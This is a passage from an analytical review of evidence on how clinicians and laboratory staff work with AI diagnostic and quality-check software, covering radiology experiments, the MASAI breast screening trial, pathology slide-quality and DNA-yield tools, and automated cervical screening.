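| Session | Missed cancers when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
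|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results clearly misled the radiologists, but the evidence about record-keeping is much weaker. The difference in unneeded follow-up between "kept" and "deleted" was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it amounts to only about two of 40 readings (five radiologists reading eight images each). The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit or a complaint, which could make the effect of record-keeping smaller than in practice.

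Even if the effect is real, deleting the output would be a poor remedy, because the laboratory could no longer compare reviewers' answers with the software's to see how often either was wrong. The laboratory might do better to keep both answers on file and tell staff they may disagree with the software.

These experiments lasted only a few sessions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the scans the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled over the study. The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists learned the flags were usually right, or that they checked them less carefully as their workload grew.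 Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so a department's average can hide large differences between reviewers.

### Giving each case to a person or the software

If reviewers misuse the AI's advice, a laboratory could let the AI decide some cases and give the rest to reviewers who don't see its output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would work better than showing every reviewer the AI's answer. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimated probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

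The AI matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average performance did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they couldn't combine it well with the AI's answer.

The researchers explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form:

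log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the reader's own judgement)

For a reader who weighs everything correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In the experiment, *d* was close to 1 but *b* was lower, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's answer as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

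For example, suppose a pathologist puts the odds that a biopsy is inadequate at 1 to 4, or 20%. The software then flags it, and flags are four times as common among inadequate biopsies as among adequate ones. If the two judgements were independent, the odds would rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. But suppose both were based on the same pale stain, and among biopsies that look this doubtful, flags are only 1.5 times as common for inadequate ones as for adequate ones. The correct odds would then be 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A pathologist who counts the flag as independent evidence but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. This is closer to 27% than the 50% that full weight would give, so the low weight partly makes up for the double counting.

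In the model, giving advice too little weight wastes some of its value but doesn't make people perform worse than they would without it, whereas double counting can. This fits the experiment, where seeing the AI's advice helped radiologists when the AI was confident that disease was absent and hurt them when it was uncertain. Even where the advice helped, the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its advice. Where the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its answer.

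The best arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give most of the others to a radiologist working alone. With radiologists paid about $10 per patient, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer.

This finding that radiologists underuse advice is compatible with the mammography results, because someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.4 gives too little to good advice and too much to bad advice. Dratsch and Bernstein either measured only the effect of bad advice or compared it with the effect of good advice, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the average effect of a real program. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on belief updating, also found that people gave AI advice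 too little weight.

A laboratory could try the same division for specimen adequacy. It might accept the software's result for biopsies estimated to be well above or below the cut-off, and have a pathologist review the borderline ones without seeing the estimate. This makes most sense if the pathologist has extra information, such as the glass slide or a smear from the same procedure. The mix of cases would differ from the X-ray study's, which used a program introduced in 2019 and considered one abnormality at a time. The laboratory would have to check that the software's confident estimates are more accurate than its reviewers' estimates.

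In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a simple way to choose whether the AI or a person decides each case, which they tested on fact-checking. They first measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing each level of AI confidence. As in learning to defer, the AI or the person then decides the case, whichever is more likely to be right, but here the person has seen the AI's answer. This works only if the AI's confidence matches its real accuracy.

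A second stage of the experiment confirmed that it was best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining cases made no detectable difference, so the fact-checking results support dividing the work but give less reason to hide the AI's output. The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing the AI, a 2024 model, with a leading model from 2026. People would still receive some cases, but the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. A laboratory should repeat its measurements when it upgrades its software, because reviews that once improved results may no longer do so.

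### One reader or two in breast screening

The largest test of dividing work by an AI score is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

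ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that, in earlier analyses, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers with no rise in false positives. If every mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, a 44% reduction means about 12 in 100 went to a second reader.

Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer, since some of those detected might never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without,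 and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

ICT&Health describes the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and narrowly did so. The evidence that AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers is stronger (p = 0.031). A news report in AJMC (2026) lists three limits: the trial took place in one country, covered one round of screening, and might have turned out differently with less experienced radiologists.

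For a laboratory, the trial supports using a risk score to decide which specimens need a second reviewer. It doesn't support skipping human review of specimens the AI passes, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from the marks on the images.

Interval cancers are a useful model for measuring false passes because they are found later without anyone reviewing the original decision. A laboratory could follow passed specimens to see how many yield too little DNA. But a single laboratory would struggle to run a trial as informative as MASAI. In the worked example, software with no human review passes 50 inadequate specimens a year. If the laboratory randomly split its 10,000 specimens between two equally good arrangements, it would expect about 25 false passes in each. The 95% confidence interval for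 the ratio of false passes would run from about 0.57 to 1.74, so the trial could miss even a large difference. Several laboratories would have to pool their results.

### Explanations, uncertainty and other remedies

Vendors and researchers have suggested many ways to help reviewers notice wrong advice, but reviewers' opinions of the software are a poor guide to which ones work. In the veterinary experiment, AI-first readers rated the software as more useful than human-first readers did, and felt it had made them faster and more confident. Yet they were no faster, and they seemed to follow more of its mistakes.

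**Explanations and heat maps.** A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the program's answer. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends such displays because they give the pathologist something to check. Casu is the medical chief of a company that makes pathology software, and he cites no trial in which such displays helped people reject wrong advice.

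The chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues tested something similar, the box, under controlled conditions. When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, radiologists missed 20.7% of those cancers in the session with boxes and 33.0% without them (p = 0.04). The boxes had little effect on the radiologists' confidence. But this comparison included only four images, so the difference is two or three readings out of 20. The session with boxes also always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the fourth time.

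It is also odd that the boxes helped here, since images that the AI called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. The same problem would arise in a laboratory, because a heat map can't highlight a core that the scanner missed. Marks on individual cells might help more. Participants in the tumour cell experiment could turn on such marks and still made 38 wrong switches, but we don't know how many they would have made without the marks.

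**Displayed uncertainty.** In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. The experiments give little sign that this is enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw probabilities and still did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain. In the veterinary experiment, AI-first readers marked 20% of findings as present when the software's confidence was 55% to 59%, but 48% when it was 60% to 65% and the red triangle appeared. They seem to have responded more to the triangle than to the number beside it. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's result without a probability, so the probabilities may still have prevented some errors.

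A laboratory may not need precise probabilities. When people had to decide every case in the fact-checking experiment, a three-level signal, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as exact figures. General warnings may help even less than probabilities. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

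**A required written reason.** Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. A laboratory might do this by asking reviewers to explain their answers in writing, but the effect would probably depend on which answers they had to explain. If only overrides need a reason, accepting the software's answer becomes the easier choice, and reviewers could defer to it more. In the record-keeping experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed more false alarms when they thought the AI's answer would stay on file, which is weak evidence for the same concern. But the experiment didn't include written reasons, so it can't show whether writing them helps people detect wrong advice or changes how much they trust the software.

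The evidence for making people wait for the AI's answer is better. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which participants had to request the answer or wait while it loaded. Participants relied on the AI less and performed better, but took longer. The extra time could be acceptable for a few borderline biopsies, but hardly for thousands of scans.

**Inserted test cases.** Casu recommends training pathologists on cases where the AI is plainly wrong, but again gives no trial results. The mammography experiment gives some reason to think this could work. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a few early errors might reduce it. In the earlier screening study, inserted cases did no better than a second reader, but that study measured missed cancers, not how people respond to wrong advice.

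A laboratory could test this itself by labeling specimens it knows are inadequate as "adequate" and mixing them into reviewers' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any result from reaching a patient. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would learn after each inserted specimen whether they had caught it. If they then caught more of the later ones than the other half did, the feedback would have improved detection, whatever the reviewers said about their trust in the software. With 100 inserted specimens in each half, a rise in detection from 20% to 40% would be unlikely to be due to chance, although differences between individual reviewers would make the result less certain.

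## Automated quality checks in working pathology laboratories

Most laboratories that scan their slides still check the images by eye. In *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice*, Montezuma, Monteiro and colleagues (2022) note that some laboratories open every image, some open a sample and some open none. For *Use of quality checks and processes across digital histopathology*, Pye, Brettle and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 members of a research consortium and found that fewer centres ran rigorous checks after scanning than at earlier steps.

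*An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology* (Iwuajoku, Ekici and colleagues, 2025) describes an accredited university laboratory in Munich that scans 800 to 1,000 slides a day. Its scanning team opens two slides from each rack of 20 and rescans any that are blurred. Pathologists can also report a bad image from the viewing software. In one month they reported 29 of 20,635 slides for low quality, or about one in 700.

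At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, a technician checks the overview photograph of every slide for obvious faults (Schüffler, Geneslaw and colleagues, 2021, *Integrated digital pathology at scale*). If a Leica scanner gives an image a quality score below 90, the technician opens the image to check its focus. Technicians also open every image from one make of scanner and every tenth image from two others, whatever the score. Before it had any AI to audit, the hospital was therefore combining review of flagged images with something close to an audit sample.

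### Why manual error rates differ so much

Published error rates for scanned slides run from about 0.1% to 61%.

| Laboratory | Who looked | What they looked at | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Pathologists, during diagnosis | 20,635 routine slides | A fault worth reporting | 0.14% |
| Porto | The scanner | 2,172 test slides | An error message | 2.1% |
| Porto | Pathologists and scientists | 2,963 test slides | A fault that might matter | 3.5% |
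| Porto | The same people | The same slides | Any visible fault | 18.4% |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | Two senior technicians | The same 347 slides on 16 scanners | Any error, including an unread barcode | 8% to 61% per run |

The Porto figures come from Montezuma and colleagues, who tested two scanners at a private laboratory. The people checking the images could have reported a fault rate of 18.4% or 3.5%, depending on whether they counted small blurred areas unlikely to affect a diagnosis, which made up most of the faults.

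Equipment matters too. In *Digital slide scanning at scale*, Ardon, Manzo and colleagues put the same set of slides through every scanner at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so differences between slides can't explain the range from 8% to 61%. Depending on the scanner, 0% to 21% of images had missing tissue. Up to 26% of slides had unread barcodes, which have no bearing on whether a pathologist could read the image. These were test runs of scanners from seven manufacturers, so the range doesn't describe the hospital's routine output.

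The low Munich figure depends on pathologists reporting faults. Munich and Porto use the same model of scanner. In Porto, 35 slides (1.2%) had a significant fault that was not explained by a bubble, a fold or some other problem with the slide itself. If Munich had the same rate, about 220 such images would have reached pathologists unchecked that month, but they reported only 29. Munich's scans may be better, since Porto was still testing its system. But in the experience of Browning, Jesus and colleagues (2024, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow*), pathologists tend to use the glass slide instead when an image is poor, because reporting the image interrupts their work.

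In Porto, people also found 59 slides that the scanner had scanned twice or not read, without giving any warning. Software that checks images can't flag a slide that has no image, so a laboratory needs a separate count of slides against scans.

Browning and colleagues cite an estimate that a full manual check requires one full-time member of staff for every three or four high-throughput scanners, and they doubt that many laboratories could afford this.

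### PathProfiler in Oxford

Browning and colleagues work at the Oxford hospital where PathProfiler was developed, and they believe theirs is the first study of automated quality-check software in routine diagnosis. Before the study, the laboratory's staff had time only for a quick check for major problems, and almost all image faults went unnoticed until a pathologist opened the case.

For three weeks in early 2023, the laboratory's computer system sent every scanned slide from its urology and male genital cases to PathProfiler. If the program gave a slide a usability score of 0.4 or lower, a red flag appeared beside the slide and the biomedical scientists received an email with a link to the image. They looked for an obvious fault, then cleaned and rescanned the slide, and the program scored the new image. If it flagged the slide again, they decided whether to do anything more.

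PathProfiler flagged 83 of 1,254 slides (6.6%), and a specialist pathologist then graded the flagged images. The program did best on prostate biopsies, the tissue it was mainly trained on. It flagged 26 of 574 biopsy slides (4.5%). All 26 had a visible fault, usually blur, and in 14 of them (54%) the fault was severe enough to need repair. All 26 images improved after one or two rescans and sometimes a new cover glass.

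The tool did much worse on larger surgical specimens, which it had not been trained on. These accounted for 49 of the flags, and the pathologist found no significant fault in 39 of those and no severe fault in any. One kidney slide scored 0 both before and after rescanning, although the pathologist saw only specks of wax and slight blur.

Severe faults appeared on 2.4% of prostate biopsy slides, about 17 times the rate at which Munich's pathologists reported poor images. Prostate biopsies need sharp focus at high magnification, so the type of specimen explains some of this gap. The rest suggests that pathologists tolerate many faults without reporting them.

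A better score after a rescan did not always mean a better image. After the first rescan, 30 slides scored 0.5 or above, but the pathologist saw an improvement in only 24 of them. Five of the other six had no significant fault before the rescan. The score can evidently change from one scan to the next without any visible improvement in the image, so a laboratory that simply rescanned until the flag disappeared would waste time and might release an image no better than before.

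Browning and colleagues suggest lowering the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.2, because the prostate slides with severe faults had a mean score of 0.2, and those with milder faults averaged 0.34 or more. This would remove many unnecessary flags. But unless all 14 severe slides scored exactly 0.2, some must have scored higher, and the new cut-off would not flag them.

Nobody checked the slides that PathProfiler passed, so its miss rate is unknown. Browning and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and explain that they didn't want to ask busy pathologists to report bad images. They argue, fairly, that intercepting any poor images is an improvement on the old system. They also find it reassuring that the program flagged 2.7% of slides once surgical specimens were left out, since this is close to the failure rates that other laboratories report. The comparison is weak, because a program can flag the expected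 number of slides and still flag the wrong ones. The 2.7% is also too low, because surgical specimens were removed from the count of flagged slides but not from the total.

A modest audit would have left a lot of doubt about how many severe faults the program missed. If the pathologist had also graded 100 of the 548 prostate biopsy slides that passed, chosen at random, and found no severe faults, there could still have been 14 among the 548, as many as the program caught. But mixing in passed slides without marking them, as Zarella and Rivera Alvarez recommend, would have made the grading fairer, because the pathologist knew that the program had flagged every slide being graded.

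The extra step caused no measurable delay. Prostate biopsy cases spent an average of 64 hours in the laboratory whether or not the program had flagged a slide. But the comparison included only 13 flagged cases, and the confidence interval includes delays of up to 19 hours.

### AIRAQc at a cancer centre

A large cancer centre has used a commercial program, AIRAQc, on a far greater scale. The centre's results appeared in the *Journal of Pathology Informatics*, and ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026) summarises them. Each new image is held while the program checks it for missing tissue, folds, bubbles, blur, knife lines and dark marks. The program then uses preset thresholds to decide whether the image should be accepted, rescanned or reprocessed, and the hospital's clinical systems receive it only after this decision. A pathologist is therefore less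 likely to open an image that should have been rescanned than in a laboratory that releases images before checking them.

Over one month the program analysed 94,995 images at an average of 17 seconds each, and it handled more than 6,000 slides a day. At that speed, analysing images one at a time would allow only about 5,000 a day, so the centre must have analysed several at once.

The most useful results come from a trial period in which the program ran on 4,250 slides without affecting routine work. It found quality problems in 9% of cases, and human reviewers confirmed 91% of them. In Oxford, only about half of all flags involved a significant fault, but that is a stricter test than confirming that a fault exists. Oxford's pathologist confirmed some fault on every flagged prostate biopsy but judged only 54% of them severe.

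ReachMD also reports significant defects on 8% of slides, mainly blur and missing tissue, that the technicians' partial manual checks would not have caught. At 6,000 slides a day, that would mean 480 extra rescans a day. These could prevent wrong diagnoses if missing tissue would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but they would use scanner time on harmless faults if pathologists could have read most of the slides without difficulty. The study didn't measure diagnostic accuracy or later errors, so it doesn't show whether the extra rescans are worthwhile.

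Technicians continued their partial manual checks alongside the program, so they must have seen some of the images it accepted. ReachMD does not report how many faults they found in those images or how often they overruled the program. It is also unclear from the summary whether technicians can overrule the routing at all. The centre monitored more than 600,000 slides over 20 weeks and found no sign that performance had drifted. The strength of this evidence depends on what the centre measured. A steady share of flagged images would not be enough to rule out drift, because the share can stay the same if a program misses more real faults while raising more false alarms.

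With this many slides, even a small audit would be far more informative than in the worked example. If the cancer centre had audited 1% of its accepted images, staff would have opened about 40 a day, or about 5,500 over the 20 weeks. If 1% of accepted images were faulty, the audit would have measured that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

### SmartPath and the amount of tissue to use

SmartPath helps with specimen adequacy rather than image quality. It predicts how much DNA a tumour sample will yield, so that the laboratory scrapes enough tissue off the slides without wasting any. Tempus, a US company that sequences tumours, developed it and tested it in its own laboratory in 2020. Osinski, BenTaieb and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Artificial intelligence-augmented histopathologic review using image analysis to optimize DNA yield*.

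Technicians cut each block into 20 sections and stained one from the middle. For the assisted group, they scanned this slide, and the software marked an area to scrape and predicted how much DNA each section would yield. It then divided the target amount of DNA by this prediction to get the number of sections needed, so a target of 400 nanograms at 100 nanograms per section would require four. The pathologist saw the suggested area and the number of sections for targets of 100, 400 and 1,000 nanograms, and could accept one of these or choose differently. Pathologists in the other group judged the slide under a microscope, as usual.

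The trial assigned 501 bowel cancer samples alternately to the two groups. The aim was a yield of 100 to 2,000 nanograms on the first attempt.

| | With SmartPath | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yield within the target range | 70% | 56% |
| Yield above the range | 18% | 32% |
| Median number of sections scraped | 6 | 10 |
| Rejected for too little tissue | 2 of 249 | 16 of 252 |
| Accepted but never reached sequencing | 11 of 243 | 7 of 233 |

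The share of DNA yields in range rose by 14 percentage points, which Osinski and colleagues report as a 25% relative improvement. All of this gain came from taking less tissue from large samples, so the software left more tissue for later tests. About 12% of samples in both groups still yielded too little DNA (under 100 nanograms), and the average number of extraction attempts did not differ significantly.

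Small samples with degraded DNA may have benefited from the software. They reached sequencing in 5.0 days with it and 6.9 days without it. However, the group had only 50 samples, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the day of the week. The way they defined the group could also distort the comparison. They graded DNA quality partly by how much DNA the laboratory extracted, which the software was meant to change, so a sample could move out of the low-quality group if good advice raised its yield.

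The rejections deserve more attention than the yields because they show that reviewers made different decisions with the software. Pathologists rejected 16 samples without it and only 2 with it. Osinski and colleagues explain that pathologists were willing to look at the prediction before rejecting a sample. Some of the 16 rejections were probably false holds, but accepting more doubtful samples can lead to more failures later. We can check this by adding the rejections to the later failures and excluding the seven samples with enrolment or handling errors. By that count, 13 of 245 samples (5.3%) never reached sequencing with the software, compared with 23 of 249 (9.2%) without it. This is encouraging because the accepted samples did not simply fail at the next step, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

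The difference in rejections between the two groups could also be due to the pathologist. One pathologist reviewed 205 of the 243 samples in the assisted group but only 47 of the 233 in the other. If that pathologist seldom rejects samples, the software may have had no effect on rejections. Osinski and colleagues found no strong link between the pathologist and the outcomes they measured, but rejection was not among those outcomes. A trial in which each pathologist reviewed half of their samples with the software would separate the two explanations.

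Pathologists recorded whether they accepted each recommendation and, if not, whether their reason was clinical or a fault in the prediction. The counts are in a supplement. The article reports that when pathologists chose a target, they chose the highest, 1,000 nanograms, 82% of the time, and told the researchers they would have liked higher targets. Their caution seems justified, since low yields were no rarer with the software. In a simulation, scraping 1.4 times as many sections brought the share of low yields below that of the unassisted group.

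Tempus could also work out which overrides were right, because DNA yield rises in proportion to the number of sections. If the software recommends four sections but the pathologist uses ten and obtains 1,500 nanograms, each section yielded about 150. Four would have given 600, well within the range, so the override used six sections unnecessarily. If ten sections had yielded only 200 nanograms, four would have given 80, and the override would have avoided a second extraction. Few other checks in pathology allow a reviewer's decision to be tested this directly.

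### From yield predictions to automatic routing

By the summer of 2024, Tempus was running a later yield model across many cancer types. Ingale, Och and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and Deployment of H&E Image Based Model Predicting Total Nucleic Acid Yield*, report that 47% of its warnings of too little DNA were correct, down from 54% in the earlier validation. Too little DNA was less common in the later period (12% of samples, compared with 15%). At 12%, about 48% of warnings would be correct even if the model's error rates hadn't changed, so the drop doesn't mean that the model had got worse.

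Slightly more than half of these warnings were therefore false, although some of them may have been useful. If a warning leads a technician to scrape more tissue and the sample then yields enough DNA, the warning is counted as a false alarm even though it helped. Ingale and colleagues don't report what staff did after a warning, or how many failed samples the model missed.

Tempus's next program, Paige Predict, identifies samples that are likely to yield too little DNA or RNA and automatically sends them for a longer version of the step that frees this material from the chemical bonds that formalin creates. The longer step can make a poor sample usable, but it adds time. Osinski, Rachell and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Impact of AI-Augmented Histopathology Review on Next-Generation Sequencing (NGS) Success*, an abstract for the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical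 Oncology (ASCO).

They compared 12,975 samples from October and November 2025 with 17,026 from July to September 2024. The share reported as QNS for both DNA and RNA had a relative fall of 19.6% overall and 30.4% in lung cancer. They also report that about one more patient in 40 received a result, which implies that the overall QNS rate fell from roughly 12.7% to 10.2%. The laboratory also used less tissue, with the median number of slides per sample down by 16.7%.

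This before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, and the company that developed the program also ran the test. The main difficulty is that the laboratory had not yet introduced the longer processing in 2024, so the 2025 samples benefited from both a new laboratory method and a program that chose when to use it. Longer processing for every sample might have reduced QNS results just as much, and the program's contribution would then be the time it saved on samples that didn't need it. Osinski and colleagues don't report how many samples the program sent for longer processing, so we can't estimate that saving.

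Other changes over the 15 months could have raised or lowered the QNS rate. The 2024 period also overlaps with the months when Ingale and colleagues' model was in use, so the baseline may already have included some help from AI. Tempus could have isolated the effect of the routing by sending a random share of the flagged samples through standard processing during the same weeks. In *Solving cancer's tissue scarcity problem*, Tempus claims "unprecedented accuracy" for the program and writes that it has transformed the bottleneck. A fall of 2.5 percentage points would be useful if the program caused it, but it is more modest than those claims suggest.

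Leaving people out of the routing decision is easy to defend, because a false flag adds some processing time but doesn't mean a patient needs another biopsy. A pathologist's review could easily take more time than it saved.

The program has a harder task at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, where it might help decide which samples to send to Tempus for its broad sequencing test. That test needs more than 50 nanograms of material, while a smaller test at Cedars-Sinai needs 5. Osinski and colleagues applied the program to 1,082 past samples. It flagged 74% of those that had failed at Tempus for lack of DNA and 16.4% of those that had passed. It also flagged 28.6% of the samples that Cedars-Sinai had kept for its own test. The researchers conclude that more than 70% of the samples kept at Cedars-Sinai could have succeeded at Tempus.

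Nobody sent those samples to Tempus, so the conclusion relies on the program's own predictions. We can improve the estimate by allowing for its errors. If a share *f* of the samples would have failed, and the program flags failures and successes at the rates above, then

0.74 × *f* + 0.164 × (1 − *f*) = 0.286

This gives an *f* of about 21%, so about 79% would have succeeded. That supports the researchers' claim if the program is as accurate on these samples as on the ones Cedars-Sinai sent. It may well be less accurate, because pathologists presumably kept back many of the smallest and most doubtful samples, which are the hardest to predict.

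### Missing data on overrides and errors

Staff could overrule the software in at least two of these deployments, but the main results don't show how often they were right to do so.

| Software | What people could change | Overrides | Outcome of items the software passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathProfiler | Whether to act on a second flag | No rate; staff left 27 of 53 second flags alone | Not checked |
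| AIRAQc | Unclear from ReachMD's summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| SmartPath | Area and number of sections | Logged, with counts in a supplement | DNA measured |
| Ingale and colleagues' model | Not described | Not reported | DNA measured |
| Paige Predict | Nothing described; routing was automatic | None to report | DNA and RNA measured |

The Oxford scientists rescanned every slide after its first flag, whatever they thought of the image. They had a choice only after a second flag, and they left 27 of 53 slides alone because they had noticed early on that flags on surgical specimens rarely pointed to a real fault. This was sensible, since none of the 49 flagged surgical slides had a severe fault. But they were judging a type of specimen rather than each image. With only 49 slides, the true rate of severe faults could still be as high as 6%, and staff who have learned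 to ignore such flags will probably miss the exceptions.

Even a complete override rate would have given little information without the pathologist's grades. If the scientists had been free to release flagged slides, they could have released the 41 of 83 in which the pathologist found no significant fault. Their override rate would have been 49%, and every slide with a severe fault would have gone back to the scanner. Releasing 41 slides at random would have given the same rate, but about 8 of the 16 severe faults would have reached a pathologist.

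Image checks and adequacy checks leave opposite errors unrecorded. When a program flags an image, somebody usually looks at it and finds out if the hold was false. A passed image goes to a pathologist, who may never report a fault. In adequacy checks, the laboratory measures the DNA in every sample it accepts, so it discovers most false passes without an audit, but it learns nothing about the samples it rejects. Nobody knows how many of the 18 samples that pathologists rejected in the SmartPath trial, or of those that Cedars-Sinai held back, would have worked.

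A laboratory could fill this second gap at little cost. Once a patient's new biopsy has given a result, a technician could extract DNA from the rejected sample, if no one needs the sample for anything else, and check whether there would have been enough. Some patients never have a second biopsy, so the laboratory would have to record how many rejected samples it could not test.

The cancer centre that uses AIRAQc may be in the best position to study its reviewers. Its dashboards already record each technician's reviews, and it has 20 weeks of data. If technicians can overrule the program, the centre could check whether they do so less often over time, as the radiologists did when their hospitals introduced software for blood clots. Checking a random sample of accepted images would then help show whether any such change was justified.

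## Longer experience in cervical screening, blood testing and eye screening

Few of the pathology laboratories that use automated checks have examined the items their software passed. A cervical screening laboratory did so on a large scale in a trial that began in 2006, and blood laboratories routinely release most results without anyone looking at them. Between them, these services have tried placing the human reviewer at several points in the process, and some have counted the errors, though they don't judge whether a biopsy can be sequenced.

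### Screeners who see only selected fields

A cervical screener looks for abnormal cells in a sample taken from the cervix. When reading by hand, the screener examines the whole slide. With the ThinPrep Imaging System, a machine first scans the slide and picks 22 small areas, called fields. A motorised microscope then takes the screener to each field, and the screener reads the rest of the slide only if a field looks abnormal. A competing system, BD FocalPoint, shows 10 fields. It also ranks slides by risk, so that a laboratory can archive the lowest-risk ones unread.

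In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested both systems at a large Manchester laboratory on samples from almost 73,000 women. Staff read a random two-thirds of the slides (48,271) twice, once by hand and once with a machine. The people reading by hand didn't know which slides would also be read with a machine, and the worse of the two results decided the woman's care. The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning cancer or precancer serious enough to treat.

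Manual reading found 660 cases of CIN2+ and assisted reading found 608, so assisted reading was about 8% less sensitive (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%). The trial's summary gives 15% as the upper limit, but its counts support 11%. Assisted reading did worse even though staff also rapidly checked its negative slides by hand.

Screeners, rather than the machines, accounted for most of the misses. Senior staff re-examined 61 cases that only manual reading had caught. In 46, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells but the screener had passed over them. In the other 15, the displayed fields contained nothing abnormal. Hindsight may have made the cells easier to recognise, but the result still suggests that directing people to an abnormality doesn't ensure that they notice it.

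Some of these slides had few cells, and in others the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. A person reading by hand overlaps the fields, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the centre of the next. Assisted reading was also three to four times faster, and several screeners found it more monotonous. The disagreements were spread evenly over the three years, so practice didn't seem to help.

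Other studies were more favourable to the machines. In a Scottish comparison of about 110,000 samples, cited by Kitchener and colleagues, screeners found high-grade abnormalities at similar rates with a machine (1.45%) and by hand (1.38%). *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging* (Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 1,500 archived tests and found 20% more high-grade abnormalities with the machine. But a higher count of abnormal slides doesn't show that more women with precancer were found. MAVARIC is better evidence because staff read the same slides both ways and biopsies provided the outcome, although it took place in only one laboratory.

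The comparison with biopsies is weakest for judging adequacy. Selected fields are suited to finding rare abnormal cells, but adequacy depends on how much material is on the whole slide. In MAVARIC, the final results classed 1.82% of slides as inadequate with the machines and 2.83% by hand. A screener who has looked at 10 or 22 fields, chosen because they contain suspicious cells, may not notice that the rest of the slide is nearly empty. Nobody established which rate was right, though. The rates were also closer after the rapid check (2.43% and 2.85%), so more than half of the gap arose at the final checking stage.

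### Slides that no person needs to read

FocalPoint labels up to a quarter of slides "no further review", and a laboratory can report these as negative without anyone reading them. In MAVARIC, staff also read these slides by hand, which provides a rare test of what the automated system misses. The table gives the results for the 20,882 slides whose rank the researchers could retrieve.

| Software's ranking | Slides | CIN2+ found | Finally classed as inadequate |
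|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 (0.2%) | 110 (2.4%) |
| Lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 3,474 | 18 (0.5%) | 127 (3.7%) |
| Next fifth | 3,303 | 18 (0.5%) | 111 (3.4%) |
| Middle fifth | 3,270 | 29 (0.9%) | 98 (3.0%) |
| Next fifth | 3,238 | 41 (1.3%) | 75 (2.3%) |
| Highest-risk fifth | 3,028 | 205 (6.8%) | 50 (1.7%) |

The no-review group contained 22% of the slides but only 3.1% of the CIN2+. Among routine screening samples, it contained 2 of 222 cases, or 0.9%, though with so few cases the true share could be about 3%. A quick human check would have added little, since it identified none of the four most serious cases in the group. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against assisted reading but thought the no-review option deserved further consideration. Leaving a fifth of the slides unread would have missed less disease than having people read only selected fields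 on every slide.

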